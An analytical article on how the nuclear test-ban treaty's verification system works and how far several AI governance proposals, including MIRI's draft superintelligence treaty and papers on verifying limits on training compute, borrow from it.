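# AI governance proposals that borrow from the nuclear test-ban verification regime

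## How the nuclear test ban is verified

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions. It has never become legally binding because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. An interim organisation in Vienna has nonetheless spent decades building and running the system that would check whether states comply. Some proposals for international control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) cite this system as a model.

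Article I of the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) sets out the ban in two sentences. Each party promises not to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and to take no part in anyone else's. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) makes explicit that the ban covers nuclear explosions of any size in every environment. The treaty does not prohibit owning warheads, designing them on computers or producing the uranium or plutonium for them. CTBTO here refers to the interim CTBTO Preparatory Commission, which already publishes under that abbreviation, although the organisation itself will exist only once the treaty is in force.

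Article IV of the treaty provides four means of verification. The largest by far is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of sensors that sends its readings to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna. The second is consultation and clarification, which gives a state the right to ask another what happened and to get an answer quickly. The third is on-site inspection, a search of a bounded area for evidence of a nuclear explosion. The fourth is a set of confidence-building measures to account for large blasts at mines and quarries. States voluntarily notify the treaty organization in Vienna, in advance if possible, of any single chemical explosion equivalent to 300 tonnes of TNT or more. These notices help analysts avoid false alarms and calibrate their stations against blasts of known size and location.

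These parts have not received equal attention. According to Mayhew and Höfter's *Navigating the CTBTO*, delegates in Vienna speak of the treaty's "three pillars", meaning the sensors, the data centre and the inspections, but not consultation. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) likewise finds that consultation has received far less attention than the monitoring network or the inspections. That seems a weakness, since the request for clarification is when a sensor reading becomes a dispute between governments.

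### From a tremor to an inspection

North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, shows how the technical half of the verification procedure works. The treaty sets out the other half, which no state can use yet.

1. At 03:30 UTC an explosion under North Korea's test site sent seismic waves through the earth. They took 11 minutes to reach instruments in Norway, some 7,360 km away, by the account in NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (NORSAR is Norway's national data centre for the treaty).
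2. The main seismic stations send their readings to Vienna without a break. There the IDC's software matched signals from 36 stations and estimated a magnitude of 5.8. States had the data at once and the first automatic results about an hour later, according to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).
3. Human analysts then went over the software's results and brought in auxiliary stations, which send data on request. Their bulletin of 5 September drew on 131 seismic stations and placed the event within an area of 109 square kilometres. Further analysis had by then raised the magnitude to 6.1.
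4. Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but a large conventional blast makes them too. Proof that an explosion was nuclear has to come from radioactivity, typically the gas xenon, which may seep out of the ground and drift to a station over days or weeks. In 2017 none ever arrived.
5. In the national capitals, each government's own experts study the data and decide for themselves what the event was. They may add the results of national technical means, which are a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites.
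6. A government that suspects a violation can put its question to the other state directly, or through the Executive Council, a committee of 51 member states. The state under suspicion has 48 hours to reply.
7. Any state may also request an inspection, on the strength of IMS data, its own technical information or both. If at least 30 Council members vote for it, inspectors go to the area and look for such things as aftershocks, abnormal radiation and underground cavities.
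8. The inspectors' report goes to all parties, and the Council takes up the question of whether anyone broke the treaty. In a serious case the parties can recommend collective measures or bring the matter to the United Nations.

The treaty's Protocol leaves the fifth step, the final judgement on any event, to the states. The test-ban organization in Vienna supplies them with locations, magnitudes and a technical description. In 2017, it described an event in North Korea as "consistent with a man-made explosion".

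Until the treaty enters into force, the procedure stops there. Giovannini (2021), in *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond*, points out that members cannot yet use the treaty's consultations, clarifications or inspections, and that even sending their raw data to Vienna is voluntary. Governments can still meet. The day after the September 2017 test, the Preparatory Commission resumed its session and the UN Security Council heard a briefing. Mayhew and Höfter describe such emergency meetings as the Commission's way of assessing a test and coordinating a response.

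### The network and its record

Three of the network's four technologies detect waves. Seismic stations measure them in the ground, hydroacoustic stations in the oceans, and infrasound stations in the air, at frequencies too low for people to hear. The fourth technology samples the air for radionuclides, the radioactive atoms that a nuclear explosion produces. Waves arrive within minutes or hours and show when and where an event happened. Radionuclides take longer and may never reach a station, but detecting them can confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

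The treaty plans 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all, in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists how many the secretariat had certified, meaning that they met its technical specifications, on 31 December 2025:

| Facility | What it registers | Planned | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Ground waves, with continuous transmission | 50 | 45 |
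| Auxiliary seismic stations | Ground waves, with transmission on request | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of them, noble gases such as xenon | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |

Eight more stations were installed and awaiting certification, bringing the installed share of the 321 to 94 per cent. Work on 13 had not begun. Certified stations also do not transmit continuously. According to the secretariat's background document, average data availability in 2024 was about 88 per cent for the primary seismic stations and just under 98 per cent for infrasound.

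North Korea's first nuclear test is the best evidence that an incomplete network can still work. In October 2006 only about 60 per cent of the system was running and the explosion was small, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 km from the site, detected xenon-133. More than 60 seismic stations recorded the second test, in 2009, and 94 recorded the third, in February 2013. Member states had data on the third test before North Korea announced it. The network also detected both tests in 2016 and the one in 2017.

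Radioactivity has been much harder to detect. The CTBTO reports detecting xenon from two of North Korea's six tests, those of 2006 and 2013, and the 2013 detection came about 55 days after the explosion. For most of the tests, the conclusion that the explosion was nuclear rested on other grounds, including North Korea's own announcements.

Eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test, the IDC's software detected a second event at about the same place, two units of magnitude weaker. Analysts soon concluded that it was not an explosion, and by April 2018 the CTBTO considered it consistent with the collapse of the cavity left by the test. The case suggests that waveform analysis can distinguish a cave-in from a second explosion, even at a site foreign inspectors cannot access.

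This is strong evidence that the network can detect and locate explosions the size of North Korea's, but weaker evidence that it would catch a state trying to hide a test. North Korea declared all six of its tests, gave six days' warning of the first, and used a single site that everyone was already watching. If the network has ever missed a tiny test somewhere else, a list of its detections would not show it. Open Nuclear Network claims reliable detection of "all but the smallest" test explosions, and Giovannini reports that supporters of the treaty still worry about secret low-yield tests. The ban has no minimum yield, so it forbids some very small explosions that the sensors may miss. On-site inspections are meant to help close that gap, but they are unavailable until the treaty enters into force.

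### What a limit on AI training would have to check

The AI proposals would forbid a different kind of act. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, and the computation that sets them is called a training run. During the run, software feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or other data. The finished model can run on far fewer machines than it took to train it, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

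The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. AI chips perform huge numbers of these steps in parallel, and developers train the largest models on many thousands of connected chips in data centres. A FLOP threshold is the total above which a rule applies. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

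If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40 per cent of that capacity goes to useful work, 10,000 such chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in roughly 29 days. Twice as many chips would need half the time, and a quarter as many would need about four months. Because the total number of operations matters, a monitor who knows how many chips a data centre holds still needs to know how long they ran and on what.

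Regulators like to measure training computation because more of it has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate the total before a run begins. But computation is only a proxy for capability. As training methods improve, the same ability takes less computation, so a threshold set one year may be too high a few years later. The test ban needs no threshold because it prohibits every nuclear explosion. Its analysts have to establish that a nuclear explosion happened, whereas an AI monitor would have to establish that a permitted kind of computation had exceeded the threshold.

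Nuclear powers that consider giving up tests are in much the same position as two rival states that agree to stay below a certain number of FLOP. Each state may want the agreement but fear that the other will secretly exceed the limit and gain a more capable model, and that it will have given up its own for nothing. Neither has much reason to take the other's word, so both would want evidence. A state that keeps to the limit also has an interest in proving it, preferably without opening its data centres and trade secrets to a competitor.

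### Forbidden events and permitted activities

Nuclear verification has two well-developed ways to supply such evidence. CTBT monitoring searches for a forbidden event that could happen in any country or ocean. FAS's *Article IV*, from an article-by-article commentary on the treaty, presents the breadth of this coverage as a deterrent to evasion. States need not open their ordinary nuclear activities to the monitors, and the CTBTO's *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2025) assures governments that there are "no mandatory reports or routine inspections" under the treaty. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) instead cover lawful facilities, such as reactors and enrichment plants. A state declares its sites and nuclear material, and inspectors return repeatedly to check the accounts, seals and cameras for signs that material has left peaceful use. An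 AI training run above an agreed limit resembles a nuclear test in being a forbidden event with a beginning and an end, but like the diversion of nuclear material, it would happen at a facility that also has lawful uses, in this case a building full of chips.

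## Which AI proposals cite the test-ban treaty, and for what

Most people who write about policing AI training by treaty seem to look first to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI through its chips, describes the nuclear safeguards regime as a "widely invoked reference point", and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "vital role model". Others look to the chemical weapons treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) draws a comparison with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors can visit a site when one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspects another of cheating. The test ban seems to come up less often, and proposals that mention it may borrow a great deal from it or very little.

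An AI proposal can relate to the CTBT in four ways. It borrows the treaty's *architecture* if it copies the arrangement of its parts, such as a worldwide sensor network backed by inspections, and names the treaty or its organisation as the model. It borrows a *clause* if it takes a particular rule or wording and credits the treaty. It cites the treaty as *precedent* if its design comes from elsewhere and it uses the test ban as evidence that states have already accepted or built something comparable. It shows a *resemblance* if it is similar to the CTBT but never names it, in which case the similarity may come from a shared source or from chance.

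A rough way to tell whether a proposal borrows from the test ban or only cites it as a precedent is to remove every mention of the test ban from the document. A proposal that only cites the precedent loses an example and is otherwise unchanged, while one that borrows an architecture or clause loses the stated source for it.

### A monitoring network on the CTBTO's pattern

The clearest case of an AI proposal borrowing the test-ban treaty's verification design is *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published in June 2026. They leave aside whether the United States and China would ever sign an AI treaty and ask what inspection system such a treaty would need. The post came out of a two-day event in April, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with treaty datasets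 from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

Their evidence is a database of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, drawn from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. They distinguish mutual inspection, in which states inspect each other, from institutional inspection, in which an organisation, either existing or created by the treaty, inspects them. Bilateral treaties rely on mutual inspection 95 per cent of the time and on institutional inspection 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, the institutional share is 47.4 per cent. Their explanation is that two governments can arrange visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate. A neutral secretariat's findings are also harder to dismiss as political.

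From this they conclude that a multilateral AI treaty has "strong historical precedent" for institutional inspectors. That is fair as a comparison with bilateral treaties, although slightly less than half of the multilateral mechanisms (47.4 per cent) had such inspectors. The percentages are also based on small numbers. If every mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, only one split of the 99 fits the percentages, with institutional inspectors in 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. That makes only 21 mechanisms with institutional inspectors. Treaties average three mechanisms each, so some of those 21 probably come from the same treaty, and one well-equipped organisation could change the percentages considerably.

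Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other. Their examples are the IAEA's cameras, seals and data links at declared sites, and the CTBTO's network of 337 facilities. They infer that AI verification should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as the backstop. But the rate only records which tools past organisations had, and doesn't measure how well remote monitoring would work on a data centre.

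They also find that all 10 clauses in the database that forbid interference with national technical means (states' own monitoring systems), and all 7 that forbid concealment, are in bilateral agreements. This appears to conflict with Article IV of the multilateral CTBT. They want a multilateral AI treaty to leave national monitoring unobstructed, since states will probably want to track power use and chip shipments themselves.

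The proposal that follows is for a new organisation "modeled institutionally on the OPCW" but "architecturally leveraging lessons from the CTBTO", which puts it in the architecture class. It borrows the layering from the CTBTO and, from the OPCW, mainly the way of involving industry, which makes sense when private companies run so many of the data centres.

The main layer would be a Global AI Monitoring Network that draws on sources such as power-grid and chip-export data. The second would be on-site inspections, triggered by an anomaly in the data, a request from a member state or, for the most important facilities, a routine schedule. The third would be a right of challenge that works automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is necessary because formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when a great power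 backed the suspect.

Of the CTBT's three pillars, the post borrows the sensors and some of the inspections but leaves out the international data centre. It keeps the treaty's sequence of network first and inspectors second. It adds routine visits and an automatic trigger for inspections, both of which the CTBT lacks, since a CTBT inspection needs a state's request and a vote. The post also has no interim secretariat or national data centres, although it ends with a call for multilateral information sharing.

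They acknowledge that AI differs from the weapons covered by arms control in three ways. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. And AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons protocols of 1997 largely still hold. The pay gap and the pace of change would be problems for any inspectorate. The dual-use problem most affects the part taken from the CTBTO, because remote sensors are of little use unless their readings can indicate a violation.

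The post is better read as a sketch of an organisation than as a worked-out design. It is short, does not estimate what the network could detect or what it would cost, and describes staffing, trigger calibration and access rules as "the substantive work ahead".

### A clause from the missile-defence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is far more detailed. It contains a complete draft treaty, with a commentary on the precedents for each article. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that considers superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a threat to human survival. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, for decades if necessary, until someone knows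 how to build it safely.

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states and be the initial members of its Executive Council, which would make every new decision by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. That limit is a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and inspectors from both countries would have to be on site to give it. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. As a last resort, it would permit sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence.

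Monitoring chips makes these limits checkable. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would have to be housed in a facility declared to the Technical Body. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored range, but reaching the prohibited range would be impractical. Monitoring declared sites in this way is much more like IAEA safeguards than a search for nuclear explosions.

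The CTBT appears in the commentary on Article X, under which each party may monitor the others by national technical means and promises not to obstruct the others' monitoring. According to the commentary, the draft "borrows language from the ABM treaty", the US–Soviet agreement of 1972 that limited missile defences, and "similar language" exists in Article IV of the CTBT and in two US–Russian missile treaties. The CTBT is therefore cited as one of three parallels to wording taken from the ABM treaty.

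The draft uses "CTB" throughout to mean the Coalition Technical Body. The letters are also a common abbreviation for a comprehensive test ban, so a search for them could wrongly suggest that the draft refers to one often.

The authors' procedure for settling disputes follows the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows a state up to 10 days to answer another's request for clarification. They shorten this to 5 days because digital developments spread so fast, and remark that even 5 may be too long. The CTBT, which most of the world has signed, already sets a limit of 48 hours. It would have been a better precedent for the faster deadline they want, but their commentary on the article does not use it.

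Scher and colleagues rely more on older test bans in their draft than on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their underground tests to 150 kilotons, to show that states accept numerical caps. A limit on FLOP has the same form, since it allows an activity only up to a set number. The CTBT can't serve as a precedent for such caps because it has no threshold.

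They also cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground tests because they were difficult to detect. They compare it to a variant in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones as intelligence services get better at finding them. Both older treaties are partial solutions, shaped by what states could verify or were willing to give up at the time, which may be why they fit AI training more easily than a total ban does.

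The draft's challenge inspections of suspected sites are, according to the commentary, "modeled after" those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft takes neither its architecture nor any clause from the CTBT, which it cites once as a precedent for a rule on national monitoring.

### Inspections and sensors as precedents

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. It gives a precedent for each method and a way to evade it, but does not propose an organisation. Five of the methods, including satellite imagery and energy monitoring, need no cooperation from the suspected state. Three depend on access for inspectors, and the other two rely on chips that report their location or use.

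Wasil and colleagues cite the CTBTO as a precedent for only one of their ten verification methods, the inspection of factories that make AI chips. They write that although the treaty is not in force, the organisation "has established protocols for on-site inspections", which a member state could request and which could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres. The match is odd because a CTBT team would search a wide area for the site of a possible explosion, while a chip factory has a known address. Inspectors there would estimate the factory's output from such things as its floor area and the number of its lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the chips. The OPCW's visits to chemical plants, which the paper cites just before, are a much closer match, since they include a tour, an inspection plan and a review of the records.

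For data centres they draw on other models. New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, and the inspectors mostly counted and confirmed hardware. The IAEA puts numbered seals on nuclear material that show whether anyone has opened a container. They take the idea of short-notice inspections from the OPCW. The remote-monitoring side of test-ban verification appears only indirectly, through an example in which Open Nuclear Network, a private organisation, used commercial satellite images rather than the CTBTO's sensors to reveal activity at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

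The paper takes a fairly modest point from the CTBT, that governments have already worked out rules for letting foreign inspectors search their territory. The point has some force, though no state has yet had to admit a team under those rules. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the designers of a future AI agency look to the IAEA and the OPCW for lessons.

An earlier work, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), examines the network much more closely. It studies treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Russian arms limits, and test bans to assess whether states could verify an agreement on the training of large AI models and what they would have to prepare beforehand.

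Baker's case study covers much of the CTBT's verification system, including the early start of the sensor network, the data centre and the vote on inspections. Baker puts the CTBTO's verification budget at roughly $100 million in 2020, against about $150 million for the IAEA's verification work in 2022. By that comparison, a worldwide sensor network costs about a third less than an inspectorate for the world's nuclear material.

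Baker finds that the strongest system in each family has had "zero known major failures". For test bans, that system is the CTBTO's network. It detected North Korea's tests, but there has been no clear case of a state secretly breaking a test ban since the network was built. The most serious suspected case, a possible nuclear test in 1979 known as the Vela incident, happened long before that.

Baker mostly relies on precedents other than the test ban when discussing AI. Baker considers verification by mechanisms built into chips, with inspectors checking that the mechanisms are present and intact, and concludes that with enough preparation the difficulties would be no greater than those nuclear arms control has already managed. Baker uses the IAEA's system as the benchmark for acceptable cost. The precedents on secrecy also come from outside the test ban. Nearly all states have told the IAEA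 where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

Baker recommends, as one of two recommendations, that states build "an initial, incomplete verification system" whose gaps they can close quickly once the political will is there. The CTBTO would have been a natural example, since its network has grown for decades under a treaty that is still not in force. The report's summary instead cites the IAEA, which began with research reactors and went on to cover all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union, which inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore uses the CTBT as a precedent, more for detection at a distance than for anything in the AI scheme.

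### Likeness without the name

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (June 2025), a six-page brief by independent scientists, mentions neither the CTBT nor the IAEA. Its main proposal is an international system for sharing information about the most capable models. Before a large training run, for instance one above 10²⁶ FLOP, the developer would notify its own government or "a designated international body". The company renting out the computing power would check that the developer had given notice before letting it use the machines.

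The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants an international body to receive notice before the large training runs that worry governments, and it sees these notices as a possible step towards a licensing system. They resemble the test ban's voluntary notices of big chemical explosions only superficially, because those concern harmless blasts. The test ban also has nothing comparable to a licensing system, since no one can get a licence for a nuclear explosion.

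The brief also reports that expert estimates for building verification into chips, in a form that rival states could trust, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It credits its account of verification's purposes (detecting violations, deterring them and building confidence) to a draft of Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a study led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

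A proposal can also resemble the CTBT but draw on another treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to MIRI's agreement on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same FLOP limits as that agreement but a different governing structure. An International Superintelligence Agency would consist of a conference of all parties, an Executive Council of 15 and a Technical Secretariat, and a majority of the Council could order an inspection. The CTBT provides for the same three organs in its own organisation, but the older OPCW has them too, and the notes to the draft's article on the agency describe the OPCW and the IAEA.

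Some people contributed to more than one of these documents, so the documents should not be counted as independent judgements for or against the CTBT. Peter Barnett co-wrote both the Wasil and colleagues paper and the MIRI agreement. Aaron Scher, Mauricio Baker and Benjamin Harack took part in the expert roundtable for the UN brief. If a small circle of researchers prefers the IAEA or the OPCW, that preference will appear in several papers, whether they have good reasons for it or simply know those two organisations better.

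### The documents compared by feature

Five features of the CTBT system matter most for comparison: a secretariat that works before the treaty enters into force, a sensor network, an international data centre, national data centres, and inspections that monitoring data can prompt. A dash means the paper neither proposes the feature for AI nor discusses the CTBT's version of it.

| Document | Interim secretariat | Sensor network | International data centre | National data centres | Data-triggered inspection |
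|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | – | Proposed, with the CTBTO as model | – | – | Proposed, as part of the layering credited to the CTBTO |
| Scher and colleagues | Open: a staged implementation may or may not include one | Sensors inside declared sites, with the IAEA as precedent | An information division, with the IAEA among its precedents | Full data for US and Chinese verification teams, not credited to the CTBT | Proposed, on the model of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
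| Wasil and colleagues | – | States' own remote sensing, with the IAEA as precedent | – | – | CTBT cited, but for inspections at a state's request |
| Baker | CTBT's early operation described; a partial early system advised for AI | CTBT's network described as a success | CTBT's centre described | – | CTBT's procedure described |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | – | Remote power and bandwidth meters, no treaty named | A body to receive notices, no treaty named | – | – |

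Nothing in the national data centre column is credited to the CTBT. The closest entry is the rule in MIRI's agreement that the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, which would then judge for themselves. In the international data centre column, the CTBT appears only in Baker's description of Vienna. This comparison covers only five documents, and another proposal may well fill these gaps. Part of the reason for them may be that most of the five are about techniques for catching a violator, and Wasil and colleagues expressly leave the design of an international agency to later work. The CTBT's data centres and interim secretariat serve a different purpose, which is to let governments that distrust each other work from the same evidence before they have agreed on anything binding.

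## A secretariat that works before the treaty is in force

The Provisional Technical Secretariat in Vienna runs the test ban's sensors and data centre. It had 340 staff in July 2025 and a budget of $139.31 million for the year, although the treaty is not yet in force. The drafters probably did not expect a long wait, since they provided for a special conference if the treaty was still not in force three years after it opened for signature. Governments had held thirteen of these conferences by September 2023.

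### The rule that names 44 states

Signing a treaty usually shows only that a government intends to join it. The state becomes bound once it has ratified the treaty, which often takes a vote in parliament, and enough other states have done the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states to enter into force, while the CTBT needs ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2.

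According to the CTBTO, the states on the list took part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, and also appeared on the IAEA's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Requiring all of them to ratify protects each from being bound while a rival with nuclear technology stays free to test, but it also lets any one of them keep the treaty from entering into force.

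Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but never ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying that it was matching the American position. It remains a signatory. In August 2025 the CTBTO counted 187 signatures and 178 ratifications, the same number of ratifications as before Russia's withdrawal, because Papua New Guinea had ratified in the meantime. But Papua New Guinea is not one of the 44 states listed in Annex 2, so the number of Annex 2 ratifications still fell from 36 to 35.

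*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) studied the "ratification gap", the share of signatories that have not ratified, in a database of 128 arms control agreements. It put the gap at 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 28 per cent for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, all of which are in force. The CTBT's gap is under 5 per cent, but the treaty is not in force because that depends on which states have ratified, not on how many.

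Anyone drafting an AI treaty would face the same choice. A limit on training that bound 60 countries but neither the United States nor China would achieve very little, so there is a good case for naming those two. But each additional country named could also veto the treaty's entry into force. A longer list might also become outdated, since the countries with the largest data centres today may not be the ones that matter in ten years. Annex 2, for example, still reflects which countries had reactors in 1995 and 1996.

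### What the signatories set up in 1996

The CTBT provides for a permanent organisation, but only once the treaty enters into force. On 19 November 1996, the signatories adopted a resolution creating the CTBTO Preparatory Commission. According to Mayhew and Höfter, they did so because they felt that the verification system would have to be fully operational on the day the treaty became binding. Because the Commission rests on the signatories' resolution, it could start work without waiting for the 44 states whose ratification is required for the treaty to enter into force.

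All 187 signatories are members, whether or not they have ratified. They meet in a plenary, with one working group for the budget and another for verification, and try to decide everything by consensus. The secretariat carries out the tasks they give it.

Each member also owes a yearly contribution based on the United Nations scale, which charges richer countries more. The Commission collected over 90 per cent of what members owed in 2022 and in 2023, although some states have been in arrears for years. A member that has not paid in full within a calendar year of the request for payment loses its vote until it does, unless the Commission accepts that the failure was beyond the member's control. Contributions totalled about $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025, or some $108 million a year. Only about 18 per cent of that went into the fund for installing and upgrading stations.

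The secretariat uses its budget to build and certify stations, run the network and the data centre in what it calls provisional mode, and pass the results to governments. It trains station operators and keeps a roster of about 240 "surrogate inspectors" for inspections that states cannot request until the treaty is in force. It also helps states write the national laws they will need, and lobbies those that have not ratified.

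The Commission cannot compel states to do anything. It has no right to their data, and it depends on the consent of each country that hosts a station. According to the CTBTO's 2025 background document, 50 of the 89 host states had signed agreements with the Commission by July 2023, and 42 of those were in force. The agreements cover matters such as customs clearance and tax exemptions for equipment, which make repairs quicker and cheaper.

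### Agency, interim commission or treaty first

An inspection agency can exist before the ban it verifies. The IAEA opened in 1957 under its own founding treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries renounce nuclear weapons, entered into force in 1970 and greatly expanded the agency's work.

A preparatory commission starts later, when states have signed a ban that is not yet binding. The chemical weapons treaty's commission worked from 1993 until 1997, when the treaty entered into force and the OPCW took over. The test-ban treaty's commission in Vienna has been working under an unratified ban for almost thirty years.

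The remaining option is to do no work until the treaty enters into force and creates the body. Most of the AI proposals follow either this course or the IAEA's.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants the agency first. The goal is an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, and Belfield sketches five phases on the way to it:

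1. National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, evaluate a new generation of models. Belfield expected this to happen over 2025.
2. The institutes set up ways to share data and to test models together.
3. At the recurring international AI summits, governments turn this shared practice into common safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by checking that companies have published what they promised. Trials follow of cryptographic methods that monitor computing remotely without revealing its content.
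5. Auditors visit the largest data centres, perhaps only to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring features on randomly chosen chips.

A later treaty, Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, would have members export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards, much as the NPT restricts exports of nuclear material. Belfield accepts that this could take time, noting that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding.

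Belfield also suggests a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, since each host government has so far supplied its own. It would carry work forward between meetings and check whether companies keep their commitments. Of these proposals, it most resembles the staff in Vienna, because it would be permanent and need no treaty. But it would have no network to run and no signed ban to prepare for. Belfield thinks the agency itself would probably not include China, whereas the commission in Vienna has the United States, Russia and China as members and offers all of them the same data.

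*International Agreements on AI Safety* also relies on existing bodies. It proposes a treaty requiring audits of models and of their developers' security, with an international network of safety institutes overseeing the audits.

### An agency with 120 days

MIRI's earlier treaty draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, relies on the treaty itself to create the International Superintelligence Agency. According to a note, the NPT could designate an existing agency, but AI has no such body, "so our treaty must commit parties to creating one".

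Each party has only 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a declared facility. By the same date, it must submit a register of the chips that lists their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. The agency is supposed to monitor the move through inspections and document checks.

On the first of those 120 days, the agency would have no staff. The parties would have to meet and elect ten of the fifteen members of its Executive Council. The Council would then appoint a Director-General, who would have to recruit inspectors. The inspectors would need equipment and training.

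The draft reduces the problem by making shutdown the default in some cases. Where the agency cannot verify what chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, though inspectors or some other approved mechanism must then confirm that they stay off. Factories that the agency does not yet monitor must stop making AI chips. But training runs that need advance approval are approved automatically if the agency neither responds within 30 days nor gives notice that it needs more time, so an agency with nobody to read the reports would approve every such run.

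Scher and colleagues removed that rule from their November 2025 agreement. Because the agreement uses on-site approvals, a shortage of inspectors would delay training instead of letting it proceed.

Neither version provides for an interim commission that could hire and train people beforehand. This may be because both are illustrative texts that leave much to negotiators. The earlier draft even lacks an article on how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it enters into force, although its main deadlines run from that date.

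### Testing before negotiating

The November 2025 agreement comes with a plan for the years before it, in an appendix that Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The first four of the plan's six stages lead up to and include the agreement.

In the first stage, the United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, start tracking chips, and begin research on verification. In the second, they exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and size of their data centres, and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Other countries may also begin voluntary disclosures. In the third stage, the two countries negotiate the limits, and set up and test protocols for verifying how chips are used. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The last two stages are for using the time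 gained, first to work out how to build superintelligence safely and then to build it.

Under the plan, governments would therefore do a good deal of verification work themselves before the treaty. The plan includes no mention of a joint secretariat at any stage. It has less in common with the Preparatory Commission than with something that came before the Commission.

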